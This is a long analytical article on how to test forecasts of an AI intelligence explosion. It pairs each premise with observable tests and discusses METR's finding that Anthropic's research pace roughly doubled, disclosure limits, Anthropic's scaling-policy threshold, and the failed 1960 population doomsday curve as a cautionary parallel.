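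METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it is not confident in its current view. A rising acceleration factor would support premise 5 more directly, but a single factor of 1.9, averaged over a year, can't show a rise. Anthropic's models would have gained 29 points over the year whether their pace stayed at 29 points a year or rose steadily from 20 to 38. Halfway through the year, the two paths would have been only about 2 points apart. Some of Anthropic's unreleased models differ by nearly that much from the public models that dprkay takes to be versions of them.

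## Which observations would count against each view

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled changed some forecasts within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), while a skeptic of such scenarios replied that METR's report "is missing too much". Such reactions are easier to judge when people have stated their expectations beforehand. The AI Futures Project had done so, and even Kokotajlo's version of its model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup this large by November. Because that number was already public, everyone could see how badly the forecast did.

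Few claims about takeoff come with a number like that, but many of them could.

### A test for each premise

The table pairs each of the five premises behind the chart argument with one observation that would lower confidence in it. The last column names people in the debate who supplied all or part of the test. "Inferred" marks tests and numbers worked out from the argument itself.

| Premise | Observation against it | Metric and size of effect | Waiting time | Origin |
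|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The metric tracks research ability | Benchmarks improve but open-ended research doesn't | Time horizon up fourfold, yet experts accept no more agent-written papers out of 20 | 9 months | Method from Kirgis and colleagues, numbers inferred |
| 2. The trend continues | Growth falls back to its long-run pace | Time horizon grows 11-fold instead of 48-fold | 2 years | Inferred |
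| 3. At some level, AI can do AI research | A company passes the threshold and still needs its programmers | Coding uplift of 20, yet the company keeps hiring people to write software | 6 months after the threshold | Threshold from Kokotajlo, test inferred |
| 4. Automation raises the rate of progress | AI takes over the research but capability stays on trend | AI's share of the work reaches 90 percent, yet the capability index rises less than a third faster | 1 year at 90 percent | Indicators from Chan, Winter and colleagues, numbers inferred |
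| 5. The rise feeds on itself | The pace rises once and levels off | Anthropic's index still gains less than 42 points a year | 2 years | Condition from Cunningham and colleagues, numbers inferred |

The second row compares doubling times of 4.3 and 7 months. After one year the two paths are 1.1 doublings apart, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's time horizon. After two years they are 2.2 doublings apart, and the trend line will include more models.

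The test requires AI to do 90 percent of the work because an index would hardly show a smaller change. Cotra's arithmetic assumes that computing power supplies half of all progress. On that assumption, capability grows about twice as fast if AI does 90 percent of the work almost instantly, but only 1.2 times as fast if AI does half. People at Google DeepMind still contribute to most code changes, so its steady index is weak evidence against premise 4.

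For premise 5, Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. No company will stop hiring and buying chips to test this, so a practical substitute is to check that staff and chips are growing no faster than before. If they grow at a steady rate, progress will settle at a constant pace when the feedback loop has a constant strength below the self-sustaining threshold, but will keep getting faster when the loop is above it.

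### Why one doubling fits both views

Suppose an index gained 15 points a year before AI began to help and 30 a year afterward. Someone who expects an explosion will predict that the yearly gain keeps doubling, to 60 and then 120. Someone who expects fast but steady progress will attribute the increase to a one-time boost from coding agents and predict that the yearly gain stays at 30 or slowly returns toward 15. Both views fit the first two numbers, and Anthropic has produced only two so far.

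A third year of data would easily separate a yearly doubling from a plateau, but it would not separate a milder acceleration from a plateau. If Anthropic's pace rose by 30 percent a year from its current 29 points, it would be about 38 points next year and 49 the year after. METR's 95 percent interval for the current pace runs from about 22 to 42 points, so a reading of 38 would be weak evidence of acceleration. A reading of 49 would be above that interval and hard to explain without acceleration, which is why the table allows two years.

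The doubling can still count against Naam's skeptical view that the feedback loop has only 10 to 20 percent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In the growth equation, a loop that weak eventually makes software improve only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would from added people and chips alone. METR's estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, and maintaining that speedup would take a loop with roughly 40 percent of the strength needed to sustain itself.

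Naam could reasonably answer that coding agents gave Anthropic a one-time boost that will wear off. If β is 1 and software efficiency used to triple every year, more than half of such a boost disappears within a year. Anthropic's scores in 2027 will therefore be a fair test of Naam's estimate, provided the company doesn't get another boost before then.

The example below uses Bayes' rule, with invented probabilities, to show how much each kind of observation should change someone's mind. It starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses: that progress will compound, and that it will stay fast but steady. The observation to wait for is a further 50 percent rise in the pace of progress while staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

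| What happens | Chance if progress compounds (invented) | Chance if it stays steady (invented) | Confidence in compounding afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace doubles once | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It then rises by another 50 percent | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| It doesn't rise by another 50 percent | 50% | 90% | 36% |

The first doubling leaves confidence in compounding at 50 percent because it was equally likely under both hypotheses. A further rise is five times as likely under compounding, so seeing one would raise that confidence a lot. Seeing no rise would lower it by less, because even under compounding the rise had only an even chance of coming that year.

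Measurement error weakens the test. Suppose the index gives the wrong answer one year in five, either missing a real rise or showing one that never happened. The chance of an apparent rise is still 50 percent if progress compounds, but it increases from 10 to 26 percent if progress is steady. An apparent rise then lifts confidence that progress compounds to 66 percent instead of 83. Doubts about the charts therefore make every result less informative without helping either side.

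People who changed their minds because of the first doubling evidently thought it was more likely on one view than on the other. 80,000 Hours reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speedup in 2026, now calls METR's finding a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years. That makes sense if Greenblatt thought a doubling this early was unlikely unless superintelligence was close.

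### Shorter generations and fewer chips

By Ord's theorem, an infinite explosion needs generations that keep getting shorter. If a company's next four generations all took about equally long, that alone wouldn't count much against an intelligence explosion, because each generation could still bring a larger gain than the last. It would count against one if the gains were also about equal.

Generation time would be better measured from a model's first use in research to the first use of a successor it helped to build. Outsiders can't measure it from the dates on which companies finish training their models, because companies can train models in parallel. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, but nothing public indicates whether the first helped build the third, so a generation may take longer than the little more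 than a month between models.

Another test would hold the supply of chips for experiments fixed. In 2025 at Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments on computing power and labor, and company data have since given contradictory answers about how well one can replace the other. A simple design, inferred from the formula economists use to describe such substitution, would give some research teams a tenth of their usual chips and compare their output with that of other teams. If labor and computing power have equal weight in the formula, it predicts very different results depending on how well one can replace the other.

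| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with a tenth of the chips | Research effort with ten times the labor and the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% of normal | 4.6 times normal |
| 1 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.8 times |
| 0 | 10% | No change |

If the teams kept nearly half of their output, a chip shortage would seem a weak reason to expect the self-improvement loop to stall. If they lost 80 or 90 percent, a software-only explosion would look much less likely, because a lack of chips would soon hold back automated researchers.

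Teams with few chips would switch to smaller experiments, and their findings might not hold for large models, so the company would have to test each team's best ideas at full scale before counting them as progress. It would also have to repeat the comparison as AI takes on more of the work, because the result could change.

### What would count against the skeptics

The skeptics make several claims, some easier to test than others. If diminishing returns are as strong as Thorstad and Naam suggest, doubling times shouldn't keep shrinking while computing power grows at its usual rate. One shorter doubling would be weak evidence against this view, because reasoning models sped up Epoch's index in 2024, when AI agents were of little use in research. Three in a row, each a fifth shorter than the last, would be harder to attribute to a single new method. The doubling time of the time horizon would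 then fall from 4.3 months to 2.2 in a little over eight months, although METR would need many more long tasks to measure this.

A skeptic could still reply that the loop is getting stronger but remains below the threshold for a runaway. Progress can become very fast below that threshold, so a rising pace alone can't refute the skeptic's claim. But a skeptic who makes this reply when AI is progressing ten times as fast as before has conceded most of what the forecasters warned about.

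The claim that agents can't do open-ended research is much easier to test. Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR acknowledges the speedup it measured may not extend to "messy" tasks that are hard to define. Repeating the shadow evaluations with 20 unpublished papers would cost about $60,000 in model credit, at the original $3,000 each, plus GPU time. It would probably be harder to find 20 research teams willing to share their questions and grade the results.

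Twenty papers would give a far clearer answer than two. If experts' true acceptance rate for agents' papers were only 10 percent, they would accept six or more of 20 in about one test in a hundred. If the rate were 30 percent, the collaborators' median prediction for the original papers, they would reject all 20 in less than one test in a thousand.

The skeptics also expect bottlenecks to appear as AI takes over the work. When people still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most 10 times as fast as before, and when they do a twentieth, at most 20 times. If a company reached 8 times its old speed at the first point and 15 times at the second, chips, data and training time could not be holding it back much, and the skeptics would have lost their best argument. If research stuck at three times its old speed at both points, the skeptics would be right, and that figure would show how much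 the bottleneck limited research.

This test could come soon, since Claude was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under supervision in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. METR's judgment that no significant bottleneck is in sight covers only 12 months, so it can also be checked in late 2027.

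People who think the charts can't support any forecast should become less sure of that if forecasts from charts keep coming true. The AI Futures Project's November extrapolations predict that the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028. An arrival in that window would be weak evidence on its own, because the six extrapolation methods share data and could all be right for the same reason. A better test would be a long series of predicted scores for models that companies haven't trained yet, made with different curves and stated ranges. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons was specific enough to be proven wrong by such a test, and newer models went well past its ceiling.

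### What companies could measure

Many of these tests need figures that only AI companies have. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is automated, how fast AI improves and whether people can still oversee the process. The metrics include the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how a company divides its computing power between uses, and the capital share, or the part of research spending that goes to machines instead of people.

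According to the paper, companies can track headcount, computing power and capital share fairly easily. Tracking researchers' time takes more effort, and the paper suggests that outside groups build the software for it. Outsiders could also estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. For commercially sensitive figures, the paper recommends that companies report to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. The metrics are meant to be read together. For example, AI making more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work is more worrying than either trend alone.

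Cunningham and colleagues have a shorter wish list, aimed more directly at the feedback loop. They want companies to publish three things:

- how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient
- how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI
- what share of technical advances AI produces

Data on the growth rate of efficiency would greatly help settle the value of r, which ranges from 0.4 to 2.1 depending on the public estimate of software progress used. Data on how research spending is divided would help about as much. By one of Cunningham and colleagues' methods, if r is 1, the loop reaches the threshold when the share of research spending that goes to running AI is somewhere between 50 and 100 percent. A company that reported 10 percent would be far below the threshold, and one that reported 60 percent might already be past it. AI's share of technical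 advances is less useful for choosing between the views, since nearly everyone expects it to rise.

Chan, Winter and colleagues distinguish evidence that an explosion is likely, such as r and the bottlenecks, from signs that one has started, such as AI's share of research contributions and the pace of efficiency gains. They want policymakers to consider making companies report both. Existing reporting requirements either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

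Todd has suggested a test that needs no inside access: whether Anthropic can keep its revenue growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the industry's revenue. If it can, the industry as a whole will have sped up. But revenue depends on customers as well as research, so this tests AI's economic effects better than it tests premise 5.

After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR also recommended better staff surveys and other evidence that would reveal changes earlier. The company's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small survey. In October, METR published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. That subject overlaps with the speed of research, because faster research leaves people less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Mother Jones reports that even Cotra,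 who accepts METR's finding about Anthropic, agrees that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

### The line Anthropic drew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a public document on how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, set a numerical threshold in advance for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed if it observed or projected that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The company estimated average growth in that period at about 35-fold a year, or 1,225-fold over two years, which the policy rounded to 1,000-fold.

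Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. 80,000 Hours describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The two figures are technically consistent, but METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

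Ajeya Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". On November 5, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the statement in full. The company then said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but didn't say what it would do about them.

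The same year of research could meet the criterion under one baseline and miss it under another. METR used a benchmark index and compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025. The 2025 policy used effective compute and the years 2018 to 2024. In Kwa's timeline model, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. Doubling that pace would give 169-fold growth a year, far short of 1,000-fold, which would require a pace about 2.7 times as fast.

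Either way, crossing the line is evidence about premise 4 but not premise 5, because a company could make two years of progress every year without speeding up further.

Anthropic also writes the criterion and decides when the company has met it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy at any time, and calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does, however, aim to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports. Outside review helped here, because people who read only the August report would have thought the company was further from meeting the criterion than it was.

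### When it is fair to revise a claim

A failed prediction doesn't always refute the theory behind it. In the 1840s, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off the path that Newton's laws predicted. He calculated where the planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Both proposals were legitimate when he made them because astronomers could test them by looking for the planets. A revised takeoff claim should likewise make a new prediction that can be tested.

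The most familiar way to revise a forecast is to move its date. Kokotajlo's date for automated coding has moved later since AI 2027 came out, then earlier again. The recent updates came with published calculations and moved the date closer, so the forecast can fail sooner, although such frequent changes can make a forecaster look impossible to refute. Moving a date later is more suspicious unless the forecaster names something that should happen in the meantime.

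Skeptics can also postpone the test of their view. Davidson notes that the bottleneck argument still holds if chips run short only once there is far more AI labor. But a skeptic who relies on this now should say how much labor it would take to cause the shortage. If they say a hundred times today's amount, for instance, and research is still speeding up at that point, the argument is wrong.

Changing the metric can also be legitimate. The AI Futures Project switched from time horizons to coding uplift in August, before results on either metric had confirmed or refuted its forecasts, and Kokotajlo gave a starting value, a doubling time and a threshold for the new metric. Choosing a metric after the results are known doesn't test either view. Someone who expects an explosion can cite the famous mathematics problems that AI has solved, and a skeptic can cite the slower change in Anthropic's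 mathematics scores, without either having made a prediction that could have failed.

Claims about unreleased models are harder to test. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only in data that include companies' internal models. He may be right, and METR did see those models' scores. But anyone can excuse a disappointing public model by pointing to a better one that outsiders can't use. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing the internal scores now and letting independent testers check them when it releases the models. Someone who dismisses a failed shadow evaluation because companies have stronger models should say which future release will pass.

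The last way to avoid being proved wrong is to redefine the terms. When AI writes most of the code, a skeptic can say that research was really about choosing the right questions, and when AI gets good at that, the skeptic can name some other part that only people do. A proponent can call any use of AI in AI research recursive self-improvement, in which case it has already begun and no result could count against it. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration. Skeptics could be as specific by keeping the grading standard from the shadow evaluations and stating now how many acceptances out of 20 would change their minds.

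## Why takeoff claims are hard to test before they come true or fail

Even a forecaster who fixes the metric, the threshold and the date in advance may wait years for a clear answer. Most existing data come from a time when people did nearly all the research, and companies keep the best recent measurements private.

### Data from before the loop closed

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how to use past data to judge claims about the future on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement to be very fast. Hanson objected that anyone can invent an abstraction like "recursion", and that people should test it on near cases, where they have plenty of data, before they rely on it for distant ones. He preferred economists' existing explanations of growth, which they had already tried on real economies.

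Yudkowsky replied that recursion would be a new regime, because in every earlier case human brains had done the research and had stayed much the same however good the tools became. A curve measured under that condition can't show what happens when the system being improved also does the research.

Hanson's demand is reasonable, and near cases exist. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off an explosion. But the growth equation implies that this is weaker evidence about full automation than it seems. Suppose returns to research are 1.4, above the threshold of 1 at which a fully automated loop would accelerate. If AI supplies only half of the research effort, the loop's strength is about 0.7, and it fades. If returns are 0.8, its strength is 0.4, and it also fades. Someone watching only for a runaway could not tell these cases apart, although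 full automation would produce one in the first.

A better near test would measure the strength of the partial loop. When AI supplies a quarter of the effort, the two loops have strengths of 0.35 and 0.2. Current estimates run from 0.1 to 0.56, so nobody can yet measure the strength finely enough to tell the two apart. Yudkowsky's reply also needs a limit, because if every loop that fades counts as not closed enough, no near case can count against the theory.

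### How long a speedup takes to show

Ho and colleagues also tried to use their capability index as an alarm for sudden accelerations. They fit two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models, choosing the break point that gives the best fit, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. The alarm goes off if the ratio passes a chosen threshold.

A test of the procedure used simulated data, for which the right answer was known. A typical run had 600 models spread over ten years, each scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability grew steadily until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then grew twice as fast. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the procedure detected the faster growth within two to three months.

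Three months is about as fast as anyone could hope to detect a doubling of the pace. At the historical pace of 0.55 units a year, three months at double speed puts the best models only 0.14 units ahead of the old trend, which is the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, which is closer to what happened in 2026, when Anthropic reported a faster pace and Google DeepMind didn't.

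False alarms are a bigger weakness. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the alarm went off 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that progress has just doubled its pace, an alarm should raise their estimate to only 23 percent, even assuming it never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

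On real scores, the procedure found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That ratio of 1.95 is just below the paper's threshold of 2, so the increase didn't count under its own rule. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7. The researchers attribute the faster pace to reasoning models, but those arrived several months after the fitted break. Because a fitted break can miss its likely cause by months, arguments from timing deserve some caution, including METR's about Anthropic's coding agents.

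A delay of a few months in detecting a takeoff matters because some forecasts expect the takeoff itself to last little longer. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a scenario in which a Superhuman AI Researcher exists in August 2027 and superintelligence in December. A warning that took three months would come in November, a month before superintelligence. In practice, the public has waited longer. Anthropic's pace picked up around October 2025, but the company's index first showed this publicly in April 2026, and METR published its outside assessment that November, about 13 months after the change.

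### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and that revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious because a published recipe for faster research could bring about the acceleration that METR is worried about. But both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy protects the public rather than the company. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder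 to check.

In a text that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public can't easily judge the hidden evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach its own conclusions. People therefore have to rely on METR's judgment "more than we consider ideal". In May, METR could examine the reasoning in an Anthropic risk report, so it could say that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Nobody outside the two organizations can examine METR's November report in the same way.

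The redactions cover some of the most disputed points. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the speedup can reinforce itself. Full publication might not settle the dispute, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

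Outside evaluators' access may improve. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. But Anthropic can still redact some information, including certain details of model architecture that might well be needed to explain why research has sped up.

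Companies also have reasons to become more secretive as AI gets better at research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for keeping models internal was the advantage over competitors. Another common reason was the shortage of chips, since a company that sells access to a model has less computing power left for its own research. Others thought companies would have to release their models because they need revenue and investors.

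Even a clearly dated forecast could take longer to judge if companies use their best AI systems internally before releasing them. In late 2025, Redwood Research expected Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 to be clearly false by mid-2027. But it added that judging the prediction from public evidence could take longer if companies were slow to release their most powerful systems.

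### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about AI companies can affect what those companies do. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety measures could catch up. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, which he defined as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, was already the main driver of progress. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

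If AI companies slow down and no intelligence explosion arrives in 2027, those who warned of one can say that the warning worked, and skeptics can say that nothing would have happened anyway. Both claims are about what would have happened if the companies had carried on, which nobody can observe. People had the same argument about the year-2000 computer bug, after programmers had spent years fixing it and little went wrong.

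Some forecasters deal with this by adding a condition. The AI Futures Project's November dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. This is sensible, but if any slowdown voids the forecast, even a slight one could excuse a miss of any length. A slowdown should excuse only as much delay as it caused. If companies worked at three-quarters of their normal pace for a year, they would lose about three months, so a forecast that was off by a year would still have missed by about nine months.

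The pauses of 2026 were too short to excuse much of a missed forecast. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Even if all its progress had stopped during both pauses, it would have lost about 25 days, or a fifth of a doubling at METR's recent doubling time of 131 days. Support for a slowdown also isn't evidence that one has happened. METR was still at Anthropic for almost seven weeks after Amodei's essay, and it concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

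Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a plan as well as a prediction, and if the company meets it, that will be partly because it spent heavily to do so. The date would still be a fair test of whether such a system is possible by then, but a poor test of a trend that was supposed to hold whatever any one company decided.

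### The population curve of 1960

The 1960 forecast that world population would become infinite in 2026 is a rare case in which people extrapolated a feedback loop to an exact date and the date has now passed. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published it in the journal *Science*. In most animal populations, they reasoned, crowding slows growth. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might instead develop better technology and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

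N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and N becomes infinite. They named the day as Friday, November 13, 2026, though they gave the date an error of five and a half years either way.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates, with a typical error of about 7 percent. The curve reached infinity on the date in the title. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, using the data of their own times. The predictions had been converging on an event that couldn't happen.

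The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

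For more than thirty years the forecast looked too cautious, because population was ahead of the predicted curve. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted day. It fell below the curve soon afterward.

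The growth rate had shown much earlier that the formula was failing. According to Faktoje (2024), growth has slowed since the 1960s, mainly because birth rates fell. By the late 1970s the world population was growing more slowly than the formula required, but it had grown so fast in the 1960s that the total stayed above the curve for almost twenty more years. Anyone testing an AI forecast of this shape should therefore check whether doubling times are shrinking, as well as whether the latest model falls on the curve.

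rf.mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026?* blames the model for leaving out finite resources. That is a fair criticism of any curve that goes to infinity, but hunger and crowding didn't stop this one. People became richer and had fewer children, so better technology no longer produced proportionally more people. One link in the loop had weakened, and nothing in two thousand years of totals gave any warning of it.

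The same page shows that changing the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17 gives a curve that also fits reasonably well but reaches infinity around 2100. The single smooth curve also does not capture a change in the growth pattern. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that population first grew exponentially and began to grow hyperbolically only around 1700.

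The 1960 paper was a warning as well as a forecast. It called for cutting the birth rate by about half, and the world's birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much. Fear of overpopulation led some governments to promote smaller families, so such warnings may have had some effect. But birth rates also fell where governments did not promote smaller families, so it is hard to argue that the forecast failed because of the warning.

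### What forecasters and researchers expected

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out what evidence would change people's minds about an acceleration in AI progress. The participants were 8 people with experience in forecasting AI and 10 "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments on other subjects. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make progress three times as fast.

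| What the forecaster supposes | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Most of the disagreement disappeared once both groups supposed that AI could do long, open-ended research, because the superforecasters moved toward the experts. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected that by 2027. The evidence worth gathering is therefore about whether AI can do long, open-ended research, and the shadow evaluations are a small start. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. The experts' median estimates for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, were all above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' were below half a percent.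 Supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close that gap.

The medians are fragile because the study had only 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The question may also be hard to settle even after the deadline, because effective compute depends on when two models count as equally good, and the study leaves that to a hypothetical panel of experts. Tripling the pace would require effective compute to grow about 43,000-fold in a year, far more than the roughly 1,000-fold growth required by Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which uses the same baseline. METR's finding about Anthropic therefore does little to resolve the question. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027.

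Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers. Seventeen described AI getting good at coding first and then gradually at research, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed more about when AI research would be automated and what would follow. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

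The company researchers may have been better informed, or more inclined to believe in what their employers were building. The METR team's change of mind after seeing Anthropic's internal data slightly favors the first explanation. But the interviews can't show how common these opinions are, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. They recruited seven of the 25 through the participants' own publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and referrals.

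If METR is right, several forecasts of the 2026 speedup were too low. But Toby Ord's reading of the scores gives a speedup factor of 1.4, which would make Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 only slightly too low. So even when a forecast names a number and a year, people can disagree about how accurate it was.

Forecasters were already revising their views before METR's report. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30, and calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". Someone whose probability can double within months should perhaps not treat either figure as precise.

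Short-range questions build a forecasting track record faster. Epoch AI describes an AI Digest survey that asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, with about half of the questions on benchmarks related to AI research. A few years of such questions should show who predicts benchmark scores well. That would be a reason to trust those people's predictions about the next model, but a much weaker reason to trust their predictions about what happens once AI does the research. When many people forecast, some may also be right by luck. If 20 forecasters each had an independent 10 percent chance of getting the 2026 speedup right, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one of them did.

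### Is AI 2027 ahead or behind?

Readers can begin checking AI 2027 before 2028 because it describes the years before takeoff in detail. But two informed readers who checked it in autumn 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Naam judged in September that reality was well behind the scenario, while Mowshowitz wrote in November that reality was several months ahead of it.

Naam looked at the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without human help. In July 2026, the agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, while AI 2027 had predicted 11 hours, 44 times as long. If that length doubles every 4.3 months, the agents would need almost two more years to reach 11 hours. Mowshowitz relied instead on METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speedup, which came several months earlier than AI 2027 predicted.

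| Measure | Result | Compared with AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks OpenAI's agents finish alone, 80% success | 15 minutes in July | Far behind |
| METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, 80% success | About 3 hours | Behind |
| Time horizon inferred from GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's index, 80% success | About 11 hours | Roughly level |
| Overall pace, judged by the AI Futures Project in August | 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's | Slightly behind |
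| Anthropic's pace of model improvement | About 2 times its earlier pace in October | Several months ahead |

Naam's comparison is too harsh, because AI 2027's 11 hours refers to coding tasks like METR's, while OpenAI's researchers give their agents messier work. Naam acknowledges this, and finds that the horizon inferred from Epoch's index is fairly close to the scenario's. Mowshowitz's comparison relies on only one company, and Ord calculates a much smaller speedup there.

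Both readings can be correct, because agents that can't finish a research task alone can still make the people who use them much faster, as METR found at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's measure is more relevant to whether AI research is speeding up, while Naam's is more relevant to whether AI could keep the process going without people, as the later stages of the scenario require. Some rows in the table make AI 2027's record look good and others make it look bad, so the fairest test is to compare each part of the scenario with measurements of the quantity it predicts.

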